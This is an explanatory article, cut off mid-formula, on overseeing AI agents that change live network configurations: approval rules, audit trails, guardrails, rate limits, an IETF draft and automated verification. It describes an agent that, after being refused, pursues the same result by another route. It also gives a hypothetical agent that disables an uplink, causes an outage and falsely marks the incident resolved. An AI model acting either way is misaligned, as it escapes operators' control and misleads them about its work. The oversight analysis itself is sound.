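# Oversight of network configuration changes made by AI: logging, audit trails and human override

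## How AI systems came to change network settings

A computer network is a set of devices that pass traffic to one another. Switches connect machines within a site, routers choose paths between networks, firewalls block traffic that breaks a policy, and wireless access points connect phones and laptops by radio. Each device follows stored settings, called its configuration. A configuration change is any alteration of those settings or of the device's operating state, from editing a firewall filter to turning off a link. Until recently, a person typed most such changes or agreed to them in advance. Many companies now run agents, which are software that observes the network, uses an AI model to choose an action, and can carry the action out. Approval means a person's consent to one specific change before it takes effect, and some of the agents' actions reach the live network without it. Oversight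 of those actions has to rest on other measures, such as limits set beforehand, an audit trail and human override. An audit trail is the linked records from which a later reader can reconstruct what changed, on what evidence and with what result. Human override is a person's power to stop, pause or restrict the agent, or reverse its changes, at any time.

### What a configuration is and how software edits it

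A configuration is usually structured text, from a few dozen to several thousand lines long. One line might put a switch port on the office network instead of the guest network, and another might set a router to prefer one link and keep a slower one in reserve. *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, 2011) defines configuration data as the writable data that takes a device from its initial default state to its current one. State data is read-only and consists of status information and collected statistics, such as error counts. Roughly speaking, an agent reads state data and writes configuration data, but some interventions fit neither description well. Turning a port off and on again interrupts service for everyone on that port for some seconds, but it can leave the configuration unchanged, so comparing the text before and after would not reveal it.

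The oldest way to administer a device is the command line, where an engineer logs in to one device and types commands. Scripts can also enter commands, but they have to interpret output that vendors wrote for people to read, and a software update that rewords a message can break them. NETCONF, which began with Enns's *NETCONF Configuration Protocol* (2006), replaced typed commands with structured messages. A program sends a request to edit the configuration, and the device returns a confirmation or an error. *gRPC Network Management Interface (gNMI)* (Shakir, Shaikh and colleagues, 2017), a draft from Google, describes a later protocol that arranges a device's data as a tree and gives each item a path. gNMI can edit settings and also stream measurements continuously, which suits software that has to monitor and act at once.

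Large organisations increasingly configure devices through a central controller, which the vendor often hosts in the cloud. An administrator sets a policy once on a web page, and the controller sends the matching settings to thousands of devices. All these routes together make up the management plane, the connections and interfaces through which people and software administer devices, as distinct from the traffic the devices carry. A device cannot determine who composed an instruction it receives this way. In NETCONF, the "user" is the authenticated identity of the program that opened the session, so the device cannot distinguish an agent using an engineer's account from the engineer.

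### Tickets, maintenance windows and change boards

Organisations traditionally applied most of their controls before a change was made. An engineer opened a ticket that gave the reason, the exact commands, the services at risk and the steps for undoing the change, and a colleague reviewed it. Riskier changes went to a change board, made up of people from operations, security and the affected business units. The board met at fixed times, weekly in many firms, and could refuse or postpone a change. The engineer then waited for a maintenance window, a period of low use such as early Sunday morning, to do the work.

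The approval procedure caught errors and stopped two teams from altering the same equipment on the same night. It also meant that when something broke at five past two, the people on the call already knew what had changed at two o'clock. Making changes without approval removes the delay, but the people responding to a failure then have to find out what changed.

Approving a change takes much longer than applying it. Applying it means sending a short message to a device and getting a reply, which takes seconds. To approve it, someone has to see the request, perhaps after being woken, then read the evidence and work out which services depend on the link. That takes minutes at best, and days if the decision has to wait for a board.

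Two sources indicate how far apart these speeds can be. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) examines a large cloud provider whose data showed that a mitigation had to be in place within five minutes of operators locating a failure. The provider already used automation for nearly 80% of its incidents. *Ordered Chaos* (2026) cites reports of 5,000 to 60,000 link flaps a day in production clusters for AI training, a flap being a link that drops and comes back. That is roughly one every 17 seconds to one every 1.5 seconds, too many for a board or a person with an "approve" button to consider. Most companies run nothing like an AI training cluster, though, and the argument from volume is much weaker for an office network with a handful of changes a day.

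Joe Vaccaro, who runs Cisco's network platform business, argues that network engineering used to depend on controlling traffic patterns, connectivity and change windows, and that AI agents have broken that model, TFiR reported. He has a commercial interest in this argument because his business sells the replacement, but the older model did assume that changes could wait.

### Scripts, optimisers and language-model agents

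"Automation" covers software of quite different kinds, and the differences decide what a person can inspect ahead of time.

A script applies a fixed instruction when a fixed condition holds. The cloud provider that Namyar and colleagues studied had a rule of this type, which disabled any link that dropped more than roughly one packet in a million, provided at least half of the switch's uplinks (its links towards the rest of the network) were healthy. Anyone can read such a rule before it runs and say what it will do. But the rule doesn't account for anything its author left out, which here included how much traffic the remaining links would have to carry.

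Engineers give a statistical optimiser a quantity to improve and the settings it may adjust, and it searches for good values. Wireless networks have long used optimisers to choose radio channels and power levels. SWARM, a system built by Namyar and colleagues, uses a similar approach to respond to failures. Given a list of possible responses, including doing nothing, it estimates how fast connections across the whole data centre would run under each one, using many samples of traffic and routing, and ranks the responses by the result. In common failure scenarios, SWARM's choice was at most 9% worse than the best response. Nobody can know its decision beforehand, but a reviewer can examine the target quantity, the permitted responses and the estimates.

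Agents built on language models plan their steps while they run. Cisco's *AgenticOps and AI the next frontier in network management* (2026) describes an agent that takes in signals from network traffic, emails and web data, weighs options, breaks an abstract goal into executable steps, and carries them out through external tools, for instance by configuring a route. The same agent may respond to the same fault with different steps on different days. A reviewer can set little in advance beyond the agent's tools and permissions, so limits on what the agent may do matter more than they did for scripts.

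Real products mix the three. Cisco advertises an assistant that diagnoses root causes and then executes "automated, deterministic fixes", which means a language model chooses among scripts. This helps oversight because people can read each fix even when they cannot tell why the model chose it, but the model can still apply a sound fix to the wrong fault.

### One closed loop in a commercial product

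A closed loop is a cycle of observing, deciding, acting and checking that runs without human involvement. Marvis, the AI assistant in the Mist management platform from Juniper Networks (now part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, HPE), has several closed loops. Juniper's *Self-Driving Marvis Actions* describes them in enough detail to follow one from start to finish.

For example, when a security camera's switch port stops passing traffic normally, Marvis detects the change in the port's traffic pattern and classifies the port as stuck. It then "bounces" the port, switching it off and on so that the camera reconnects, and marks the issue "Marvis Self Driven". If the fault does not return during a validation period, the status becomes "AI Validated". To prevent endless bouncing, Marvis stops after three failed bounces, sets the issue to "Open", and lists the steps it tried so that a person can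 look for a hardware problem.

The final check establishes only that the original fault has not come back, so an action could be "validated" and still have caused trouble elsewhere. This hardly matters for a camera port, but other actions on the list affect more of the network.

| Self-driving action | What Marvis does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Port stuck | Bounces the switch port, up to three times | On |
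| Intermittent wide-area connectivity | Bounces the uplink port of a site's edge device, up to three times | On |
| Radar-related channel optimisation | Shows how radar detections shape automatic Wi-Fi channel choice | On, cannot be disabled |
| Rogue address server | Disables the port where an unauthorised server is handing out network addresses | Off |
| Loop detected | Disables the port until an administrator removes the looped cable and re-enables it | Off |
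| Missing virtual network | Adds the missing network segment to a switch port | Off |
| Dynamic capacity optimisation | Changes radio bands and channel widths | Off |
| Non-compliant access point | Upgrades firmware, one access point per 24 hours at a quiet time | Off |
| Non-compliant edge device | Updates the backup copy of the operating system, one device per 24 hours at a quiet time | Off |

An administrator turns these self-driving actions on with a button, for the whole organisation or for one site, and a site's setting overrides the organisation's. Switching an action off stops later runs, but tasks already under way finish. Juniper's guide describes the self-driving permission as disabled by default, yet lists three actions that are on by default. One of them cannot be disabled, but from its description it seems to be mainly a report on channel choices that the radio system makes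 anyway. The other two bounce ports, which alters the live network. A company that has never touched the button may therefore already have unapproved changes on its network, so anyone judging its oversight should check the settings page before asking about its policy.

Juniper's *HPE Marvis Actions Overview* describes a list of issues with the site, device, details, date and status of each. It also describes a graph of self-driven actions over time and an export to a spreadsheet file. Users can view details of actions from the last two months. When Juniper launched the dashboard, SiliconANGLE's *Juniper expands Mist AI platform with client-to-cloud digital twins* (2025) reported that a detailed activity log would allow "full auditability". The fields listed in Juniper's guides show what the product fixed and when, but neither guide lists a copy of the earlier settings.

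### How common unapproved changes are

The best-known figures come from a survey that Cisco published with the research firm Omdia in September 2026. Desmond (2026), in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, reported that 51% of 1,000 IT and network operations leaders use agentic tools in production to take corrective action in real time, and that 80% were comfortable giving AI a "high or fully autonomous role". The 80% combines 56% who would grant the role only if a human approves the actions, which most people would not call autonomy, and 24% who accept AI acting with no human oversight.

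The survey also found that 82% were comfortable with AI making some production changes on its own in some categories. If this figure and the 56% describe the same respondents, at least 38% gave both of these seemingly contradictory answers. Most likely, many network leaders want approval as a rule but would waive it for particular kinds of change. Europa Press' *El 84% de las empresas esperan gestionar sus redes con agentes* (2026), a Spanish news agency's report on the survey, lists actions that organisations already allow without prior approval, including redirecting traffic, adjusting wireless parameters, isolating suspect devices and resolving incidents from end to end.

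Cisco commissioned the survey from Omdia, according to Открытые системы's *ИИ-агенты помогают управлять все более сложными сетями* (2026), an article in the Russian trade press. Cisco also uses the 51% figure on the sales page for its own agents. The numbers differ between documents. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), a preview of the full report, counts 1,396 respondents and in one place gives the 51% as a share "of AI-using organizations". Three-quarters of respondents use AI in network operations, so on that basis the share of all organisations would be about 38%.

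Respondents reported what they use and what they would accept, but the survey did not count changes. The 51% includes both a firm whose agent restarts one stuck port a month and a firm whose agent reroutes traffic hourly, and it might include a firm where an engineer clicks "approve" every time. The survey supports the claim that agents acting on live networks are no longer unusual at companies with 500 or more staff, but it does not measure how often those agents make changes without approval.

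The volume of changes and alerts helps explain the pressure to automate network configuration. According to Открытые системы, 59% of the organisations change their production network every day, half of those several times a day, and 57% of respondents say that change management cannot keep up. Cisco also calculates that an average organisation gets about 4,100 alerts a day, roughly half of them about the network, and that a practitioner closes about 21, so clearing the network alerts by hand would take around 100 specialists. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every alert as a separate investigation, when one broken link can set off dozens. The same document also reports that false positives consume 45% of investigation time. This matters more to anyone installing an agent, because an agent that acts on a false alarm changes a working network rather than just losing an hour, as a person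 investigating it would.

Zeus Kerravala of ZK Research told Desmond that he expects agents to make mistakes, "but a lot fewer than people will", and compared them to driverless cars with their lower accident rates. He may be right, but the accident figures are about cars. A single network change can also disrupt more than a car's mistake on one road, because it can cut off every service behind a link.

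### An outage at 02:14

In a hypothetical incident, an agent detects packet errors at 02:14 on an uplink carrying 6 Gbit/s (six billion bits per second) of its 10 Gbit/s capacity. Such errors are common, and *Ordered Chaos* attributes them to ageing optics, worn connectors and faults in switching chips. The agent disables the uplink without approval, and traffic moves to a backup link within seconds. The backup can carry only 5 Gbit/s, one sixth less than the traffic requires, so the switch queues packets and then starts discarding them. Senders slow down and retransmit, and payment requests start to fail because they can't finish within their time limit.

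Disabling the link was reasonable given the evidence the agent used. The cloud provider's rule would have allowed it, because one of the two uplinks was healthy and the rule counts links, not capacity. Whether it was the right choice depends on the error rate. *Ordered Chaos* uses a corruption rate of 5 in 100,000 packets for its own tests, and at that rate the faulty uplink would have done far less harm than the overloaded backup does. Namyar and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated simplified versions of real incidents. With about one packet in 100,000 lost, leaving the faulty link in service gave the slowest 1% of connections up to 14.2 Mbit/s, while disabling it caused congestion and cut that to 3.6 Mbit/s. At a loss rate nearer one in a hundred, disabling the link could well have been best.

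The agent then checks whether the errors have stopped. They have, because the link no longer carries any traffic, so the agent marks the incident as resolved. No engineer has a ticket for the change or a reason to be watching. Staff first notice the failing payments at 02:55, 41 minutes after the agent acted, and start by checking the payment system.

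## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

Requiring approval might not have prevented the 02:14 outage. The agent would have woken an engineer and asked to disable a link with packet errors. Packet errors are a good reason to disable a link, so the engineer would have refused only if they remembered, or looked up, that the backup was too small for the traffic. But the engineer would have known about the change when payments began to fail.

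Approval gives a person a chance to catch a mistake and makes them aware of the change. If awareness were the only aim, a notification would achieve it with much less effort. To catch a mistake, a person has to study the request before the agent acts. In regulated firms, approval often has a legal purpose as well. DORA's *streamlining change approval*, a guide from a research programme on software delivery, describes segregation of duties, a common requirement that someone other than a change's author approve it.

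Suppose a company's agents propose 400 changes a day, including at night, and each takes four minutes to review. That is about 27 hours of reviewing a day, more than three people could do in eight-hour shifts. Spending 30 seconds on each would cut the total to 3 hours 20 minutes, but reviewers who had time to read a request wouldn't have time to find out which services depend on the link. A small company with ten changes a day needs only 40 minutes and could reasonably require a person's approval for every change, at least during office hours.

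### How carefully people review an agent's requests

Since the 1990s psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Much of the early work concerned pilots and other operators of automated equipment. The newest data come from people using AI agents for programming and everyday errands, so the findings apply only indirectly to network engineers.

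Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show how well they review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request partway through a session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

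Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with its classifier. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and engineers guarding their own network would probably do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

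*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that every request draws on. On this view, a reviewer who sees five requests may protect a system better than one who sees three hundred, so a company could improve oversight by asking for approval less often.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) complicates this idea. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. When asked about an action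 beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who reviewed everything.

Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result does not refute the idea of an attention budget. People who had written the rules may have felt already protected by them, but Yan's data are not enough to tell. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision to the moment when they were least prepared to make it. A network team that marks most actions "needs approval" postpones its decisions in much the same way.

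The content of approval requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, an engineer who sees only "disable interface 1/7" can't tell from the request how the change will affect traffic. A useful request would add that 6 Gbit/s will move to a link with room for 5. That information would probably have stopped the 02:14 change.

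Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejected plans must have been safe but not what the user wanted. Still, people seem to engage more with a whole plan than with a single command.

An agent that is refused a request may try to get the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, then watched the agent continue by another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. A network agent denied permission to disable a link could instead raise the link's routing cost, which moves the same traffic. A refusal should therefore cover the result, such as taking traffic off that link, and last for a stated time.

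### What change boards achieve

The best-known evidence on change boards comes from software delivery. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim's 2018 book *Accelerate* analysed the State of DevOps surveys from 2014 to 2017. According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, organisations that required approval from an external manager or board delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service, and external approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organisations with a formal external approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

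Boards also reject few changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) quotes a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they examined and that some firms' boards rejected no changes in 2019.

Boards may still be useful despite these findings. Engineers may prepare a change more carefully because a board will read it, or withdraw a weak one before the meeting, and neither effect would show up as a rejection. The causation could also be reversed if firms set up boards because their systems were already fragile. And a software release differs from a network change, which can cut off the engineers who need to repair it.

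Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a strong correlation between effective change management and availability, but none between availability and sending every change to a board. The evidence as a whole favours using a board's time differently. The board could meet monthly to decide which kinds of action an agent may take alone, and under what conditions, and leave individual changes to someone on duty. It would then be reviewing something more like a plan, with time to look up the facts.

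### Adviser or first responder

How many kinds of action belong on that list is a matter of dispute. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving language-model agents direct, end-to-end authority over live networks. They set four requirements for operators:

1. Keep the generation of proposals separate from the authority to apply them.
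2. Express each proposal in a form that software can check against policies, safety rules and reachability.
3. Apply changes in controlled stages, with monitoring and a means of recovery.
4. Keep records that link each request to its inputs, checks, actions and results.

Zhang and colleagues profile 15 language-model systems and benchmarks. Only one, Confucius, handles routine tasks on its own within fixed limits; the other 14 either give advice or need approval. Confucius had run in production for two years, and it validates a workflow before any operation that may change the network.

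Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reach a similar view from a survey of 185 publications and standards on network and IT operations. They define an agent's level of autonomy, *k*, by what the agent can reach and what stands in its way:

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

The first term is the set of tools the agent can use to look things up, and the second is the set it can use to make changes. *G* stands for gates, which are checks the agent cannot bypass, such as a policy test or a person's approval. For an agent that repairs stuck camera ports, the read tools might include each port's traffic history, and the only write tool might restart one port. A gate might block restarts of any port on a protected list. This level describes the agent's authority rather than its ability, so switching to a more capable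 language model would not change it.

Bilal and colleagues expand the formula into what they call an operational assurance contract:

$$C_k = (T_k,\ R_k,\ G_k,\ U_k,\ B_k)$$

Here *T* covers all permitted tools, and *R* is the evidence the agent must collect before it reaches a conclusion or makes a change. *U* is the procedure for rollout, rollback and audit. *B* sets budgets for time, tool use and risk. For the camera ports, *R* might require proof that traffic has stopped on a port that normally carries it, and *B* might allow three attempts. Writing out the contract makes a missing term obvious. A company that can list its agent's tools but cannot fill in *R* or *U* isn't ready to let the agent make changes. The contract is a proposed template, and nobody has shown that using it prevents outages.

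The survey offers weaker evidence for systems with more authority. Only 13 of its 185 items evaluate a language-model system in an operational workflow. One of those systems only reads and summarises, seven diagnose faults, and five can propose changes or carry out limited ones. Four of those five had been evaluated only in controlled settings such as testbeds. None of the 13 evaluations covered the whole process of proposing a change, verifying it independently, applying it and rolling it back. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that companies often publish little about their own systems. The survey may therefore understate what works in practice, but a buyer cannot rely on unpublished results.

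Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* for giving agents a much larger role, because companies built alerts and on-call rotas around scarce human attention and agents have ended that scarcity. In Tane's view, agents should investigate every alert, fix what they can and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Tane has founded a company on this idea, but the argument has force for anyone who has been woken by a false alarm. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a case in which an engineer asked an agent why about 44 software tests had stopped running, and the agent traced the problem to a setting that someone had turned on that morning.

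In that example the agent found a cause, which is the kind of work that Bilal and colleagues also consider well supported. Tane's proposal is more cautious than its title. In most of the essay, an investigation ends with a proposed code change that a person accepts or rejects, although a diagram also allows for automated fixes. Tane also suggests a sensible, low-risk trial in which a team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read-only access, and compares the agent's conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

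Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies to Tane. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects agents to fix many incidents but warns of complex ones in which agents try to help, make things worse and only then involve people. Those people must understand the original fault and the agents' behaviour at the same time, and may have to counteract agents that keep intervening. Hochstein predicts this without presenting data, but draws on accidents such as the loss of Air France 447, to which the unexpected behaviour of complex automation contributed.

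Much of this disagreement depends on whether an agent can recognize a problem it cannot solve. Tane's scheme relies on the agent to page someone when it meets one. The agent at 02:14 would never have paged anyone, because it had marked the incident as resolved. This is a good reason not to let the agent decide when it needs approval. The company should decide beforehand which changes need approval, using facts about the action and the network.

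### Sorting actions before the agent runs

Sorting the changes starts with a list of every action the agent could take, paired with the type of equipment it would affect. Each entry must be specific enough to judge, such as "restart a port that connects a single camera" rather than "restart a port", because a port may connect one camera or a whole building.

The team then asks how easily it could reverse each action. This depends on whether an opposite command exists, how long that command takes to work, and whether it would still reach the device. Re-enabling a port takes seconds, but if the port carried the management connection, someone may have to drive to the site. Some effects remain after the reversal. For example, restoring a link after ten minutes brings back the traffic but does not complete payments that failed during the outage.

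Blast radius is how much of the network and how many services one change can affect. To estimate it, the team lists what depends on the equipment being changed, then checks whether the remaining equipment could carry the load at the busiest time of day. Counting spare links isn't enough, as the 02:14 outage showed. If nobody knows what depends on a device, the team should assume the blast radius is large.

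Confidence, meaning how likely the diagnosis and the remedy are to be right, varies from one incident to the next. A language model's own statement that it is "95% sure" is a poor measure. A better one is how often the same action has fixed the same fault on this network, along with whether two independent measurements agree. Bilal and colleagues express the limit as a probability:

$$\Pr(V = 1) \le \varepsilon$$

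*V* equals 1 when an action would break a policy or a required property of the network, and ε is the highest risk the company accepts. The paper adds that the probability has to come from testing against an independent judge of what counts as a violation. Even a small risk adds up over many changes, since 400 changes a day at a risk of 1% each would produce about four violations daily.

An action can go on the allow list, the set of actions the agent may take without approval, if it is quick to reverse and affects little. An action that is hard to reverse and affects a lot needs approval every time. For actions in between, the team writes a condition that software can test, such as "only if the remaining links have 20% spare capacity". If the agent has low confidence in an allowed action, a person should decide whether to approve it. Actions that need approval should still require it however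 confident the agent is, because it can be confidently wrong. The team can also add actions to the list gradually, after the agent has proposed them for some weeks and engineers have agreed with nearly all of the proposals.

If this sorting leaves 30 of the 400 daily changes for people to review, the reviews take two hours at four minutes each. The company could instead allow ten minutes each, or five hours in total, to give reviewers a fair chance of finding an overloaded backup.

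### The Smith and Pai draft

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) contains the most detailed published rules for deciding which changes need a person's approval. Smith and Pai work for Arrcus, a networking software company. Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. They submitted it as individuals, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Internet-Drafts expire after at most six months. Version 00 of this one was due to expire on 25 September 2026, and no renewed version seems to have followed. A related draft, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Network Operations* (Rokui, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers possible uses of AI and is valid until February 2027.

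A company can adopt Smith and Pai's rules as policy, but a vendor that claims to "comply with the IETF framework" would mislead its customers. Smith and Pai say the rules grew out of operating such systems on production networks, but they give no measurements to support the numbers they chose.

Their system model puts a layer of ordinary software between the language model and the network. The agent runs on a device or has direct management access to it. It collects measurements and compares them with normal values. When something looks wrong, it sends a structured description to an external language model, which returns a structured proposal. Fixed checks in the agent's software, called guardrails, test the proposal, and another component applies the change only if it passes. The agent then measures the result and closes the incident or hands it to a person. An audit trail records each decision.

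Smith and Pai describe the language model as strictly advisory because it cannot send commands to the device. But it advises software, and under some settings its proposals take effect without a person seeing them first. Zhang and colleagues' first requirement also allows this arrangement, because an established authorisation process, instead of a person, may have the authority to apply a change. Someone who hears that an AI is "only an adviser" should therefore ask whether it advises a person or software.

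Section 6 of the draft limits the size of each action. The agent should prefer the least disruptive remedy. From least to most disruptive, the remedies are sending an alert, clearing counters, resetting a connection with a neighbouring router, switching an interface on or off, and changing a routing cost. Each action may affect only one interface, one neighbouring router or one protocol instance, and values must fall within a safe range. The agent may not attempt a sequence whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as moving traffic off a link, altering the link and moving the traffic back.

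Section 7 covers which actions the agent may take without approval. Developers write an action registry, a fixed catalogue of everything the agent can technically do. The operator picks a subset for the allow list, and can also keep a block list that overrides it. Each action has a risk level. Low-risk actions have no lasting effect, medium-risk actions cause a temporary disruption, and high-risk actions cause a significant disruption or a permanent change. By default, the agent may carry out allowed low-risk and medium-risk actions by itself. For high-risk actions, it opens a ticket and waits for approval.

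The same section sets rate limits. An agent may take 5 actions an hour by default, and this limit should never be set above 20. It may act on the same target 3 times in 24 hours by default, with a maximum of 5. For actions it cannot roll back, the default is 1 and the maximum is 2. The agent must count its actions using the times in the audit trail, so that restarting it does not reset the count.

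Under the rules in Section 12, the agent discards any proposal from the language model that is not in the registry, however good it sounds, and rejects out-of-range values regardless of the model's confidence. If the model's reply is garbled, the agent asks a person for help. Smith and Pai want operators to tell the model about the rules, which should reduce useless proposals, but the guardrails must still check every proposal.

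Under section 13, a newly installed agent cannot change anything. An operator has to enable remediation and turn off a "dry-run" mode, so one accidental click can't allow changes. Juniper's Marvis, by contrast, has two actions that restart ports turned on by default.

Section 14 lists ten things the agent must never do, even if an operator tells it to. They include deleting a section of configuration, editing routing policy, shutting down all interfaces at once, altering authentication and changing the agent's own rules. The agent also may not run arbitrary commands or operate without a working audit trail. A person can still do the permitted parts of this work by hand. The ban keeps these abilities out of the agent so that neither a tired engineer nor a manipulated model can use them through it.

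### Six actions under the draft's rules

The table applies the draft's default settings to six common actions, assuming the operator has put every eligible action on the allow list. The last column shows the results of the sorting procedure described above.

| Action | Reversal | Blast radius | Under the draft | After sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the port of one camera | Seconds | One camera | Medium risk, no approval | No approval, up to three attempts |
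| Disable an uplink with packet errors | Seconds, but failed transactions stay failed | Everything behind the switch | Medium risk, no approval | Approval, unless software confirms that the other links can carry the load |
| Raise the routing cost of the same uplink | Seconds, plus time for routes to settle | Everything behind the switch, perhaps other paths | High risk, approval | Same condition as disabling the uplink |
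| Clear an interface's error counters | Impossible | No traffic, but some evidence | Low risk, but only for a critical fault | No approval, after saving the old values |
| Add a filter that isolates one infected laptop | Seconds | One user, if the filter is correct | Forbidden | No approval with a fixed template, approval for servers |
| Upgrade the software on a core router | Slow and uncertain | Most of the site | Forbidden | Approval every time, in a maintenance window |

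The agent's 02:14 change would have passed the draft's rules in sections 6 and 7, because disabling the uplink affects one interface, causes a recoverable disruption and falls within the rate limit. The rules rate risk mainly by the type of action and give too little weight to where the agent performs it, so disabling a camera port gets the same medium rating as disabling an uplink that carries a payment system's traffic. An operator could correct this by listing important uplinks as protected, or by splitting the action into two registry entries with different risk levels.

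By default, the draft also requires an agent to ask before raising a link's routing cost but lets it disable the link by itself, even though disabling is the harsher way to empty a link. Raising the cost moves traffic to other paths but lets it return if they fail, whereas disabling the link removes that reserve. Both actions can overload the other paths, so both need the same capacity check. The ban on multi-step work has a similar effect. It rules out moving traffic off a link before working on it, which a careful engineer would do. Smith and Pai have a fair reason for the ban, since an agent that fails halfway through a sequence can leave the network in a state that nobody planned.

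The draft's risk levels and its rules on reversal treat clearing error counters inconsistently. Smith and Pai rate it as low risk because it interrupts no traffic. But nobody can restore the old values, and another section of the draft allows irreversible actions only when the fault is critical. The agent would therefore face tighter limits on clearing a counter than on disabling an uplink. The only real harm in clearing a counter is the loss of evidence, which saving the values first would prevent.

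The ban on editing traffic filters is probably too strict for many companies. An infected laptop can spread malware in minutes, and organisations in the Cisco and Omdia survey already let AI isolate suspect devices without approval. Letting AI edit filters freely would be dangerous, since one wrong line can block a whole site, but a template that accepts only the address of one user's machine carries much less risk.

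Smith and Pai allow an interface to change only to the opposite of its current state. If developers count switching the camera port off and switching it on as separate actions, one restart uses two of the three actions allowed per day. A second restart could then switch the port off and reach the limit before switching it back on. Developers should therefore register the whole restart as one action.

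The hourly limit has a similar ambiguity. If each device runs its own agent, 200 devices could make 1,000 changes an hour at the default of five per agent. A faulty update to the language model might lead all the agents to make the same mistake, and the draft sets no network-wide limit. If one central agent manages all 200 devices, the default allows it only 120 changes a day, less than a third of the 400 in the earlier example. A company should therefore set one limit for each device and another for the whole network, and stop all its agents when they reach the network limit.

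Each action that needs approval also needs a rule for what the agent does if nobody answers. For most faults, the agent should leave the network as it is and call a second person, since a link with a few errors still carries traffic. Waiting is riskier when an infected server is attacking others, so the team should decide in advance whether the agent may isolate that server after, say, five minutes without a reply.

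## Checking changes automatically and rolling them back

When an agent makes a change without approval, software has to catch the mistakes a reviewer might have caught. The checks that take the least work look only at the text of the change. Others take more work and predict its effect on the whole network. The final checks run after the agent applies the change and measure what happened. If the result is bad, the agent or the device can reverse the change.

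### Checking the text of a change

A syntax check confirms that a device would recognise the commands. Schema validation compares the change with a formal description of which settings exist and what values each may take. A growing number of vendors support schemas written in the modelling language YANG. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025) had a language model write configurations in YANG's structure, partly because a schema check can then find missing fields, wrong data types and out-of-range values.

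A valid command can still fail on a particular device. Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026), in *NetAgentBench*, give the example of a command that sets one interface to run OSPF, a protocol routers use to share routes within an organisation. The command fails if the interface has no address, or if nobody has started the OSPF process it refers to. The check therefore needs the device's current state as well as the text of the command.

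Policy rules cover settings that are valid but unwanted. OSPF accepts 65,535 as the cost of a link, but that value has a special meaning in the protocol, so Smith and Pai recommend that a person approve it. Their draft also bars the agent from altering management interfaces, which it identifies by names containing "mgmt" or "management" and by a list that the operator keeps. The list is needed when a company manages a switch through an ordinary port such as "ge-0/0/47", which the name pattern would miss.

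### Computing whether traffic can still get through

Text checks rarely detect a missing instruction. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) compared configurations from ChatGPT, Gemini and LeChat for two connected networks. In Gemini's configuration, the two border routers announced their own networks' routes to each other but did not pass the routes they received to the routers inside their networks. As a result, every other router lacked routes to four of the six networks it needed to reach. The omission breaks no syntax rule, so finding it in advance requires working out where packets would go.

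Batfish, an open-source analysis tool, does this in three steps:

1. It parses every device's configuration file and translates it into a common model, whatever the vendor.
2. It simulates the devices exchanging routes, which produces a forwarding table for each device.
3. It follows those tables from device to device to find whether a packet reaches its destination.

Running the analysis with and without the proposed change shows which paths would differ. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) turns Batfish's output into four kinds of test. Reachability requires that traffic from a router can get to a given range of addresses, and isolation requires that it can't. Waypointing requires that the traffic always passes through a particular router, and load balancing requires that it spreads over a given number of paths. A small edit can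 have a large effect on these properties. On average, the faults in the paper's test networks touched 0.44% of configuration lines but altered 6.8% of the properties, and in the worst case they altered almost half.

Header space analysis, a method from 2012, treats all possible packets at once. It represents a packet's header as a string of bits and each device as a function. The function takes the set of headers that arrive at a port and returns the set that leaves, possibly altered. The headers that can get from point *a* to point *b* are then

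$$R_{a \to b} = \bigcup_{\text{paths}} T_n(\dots T_2(T_1(H)))$$

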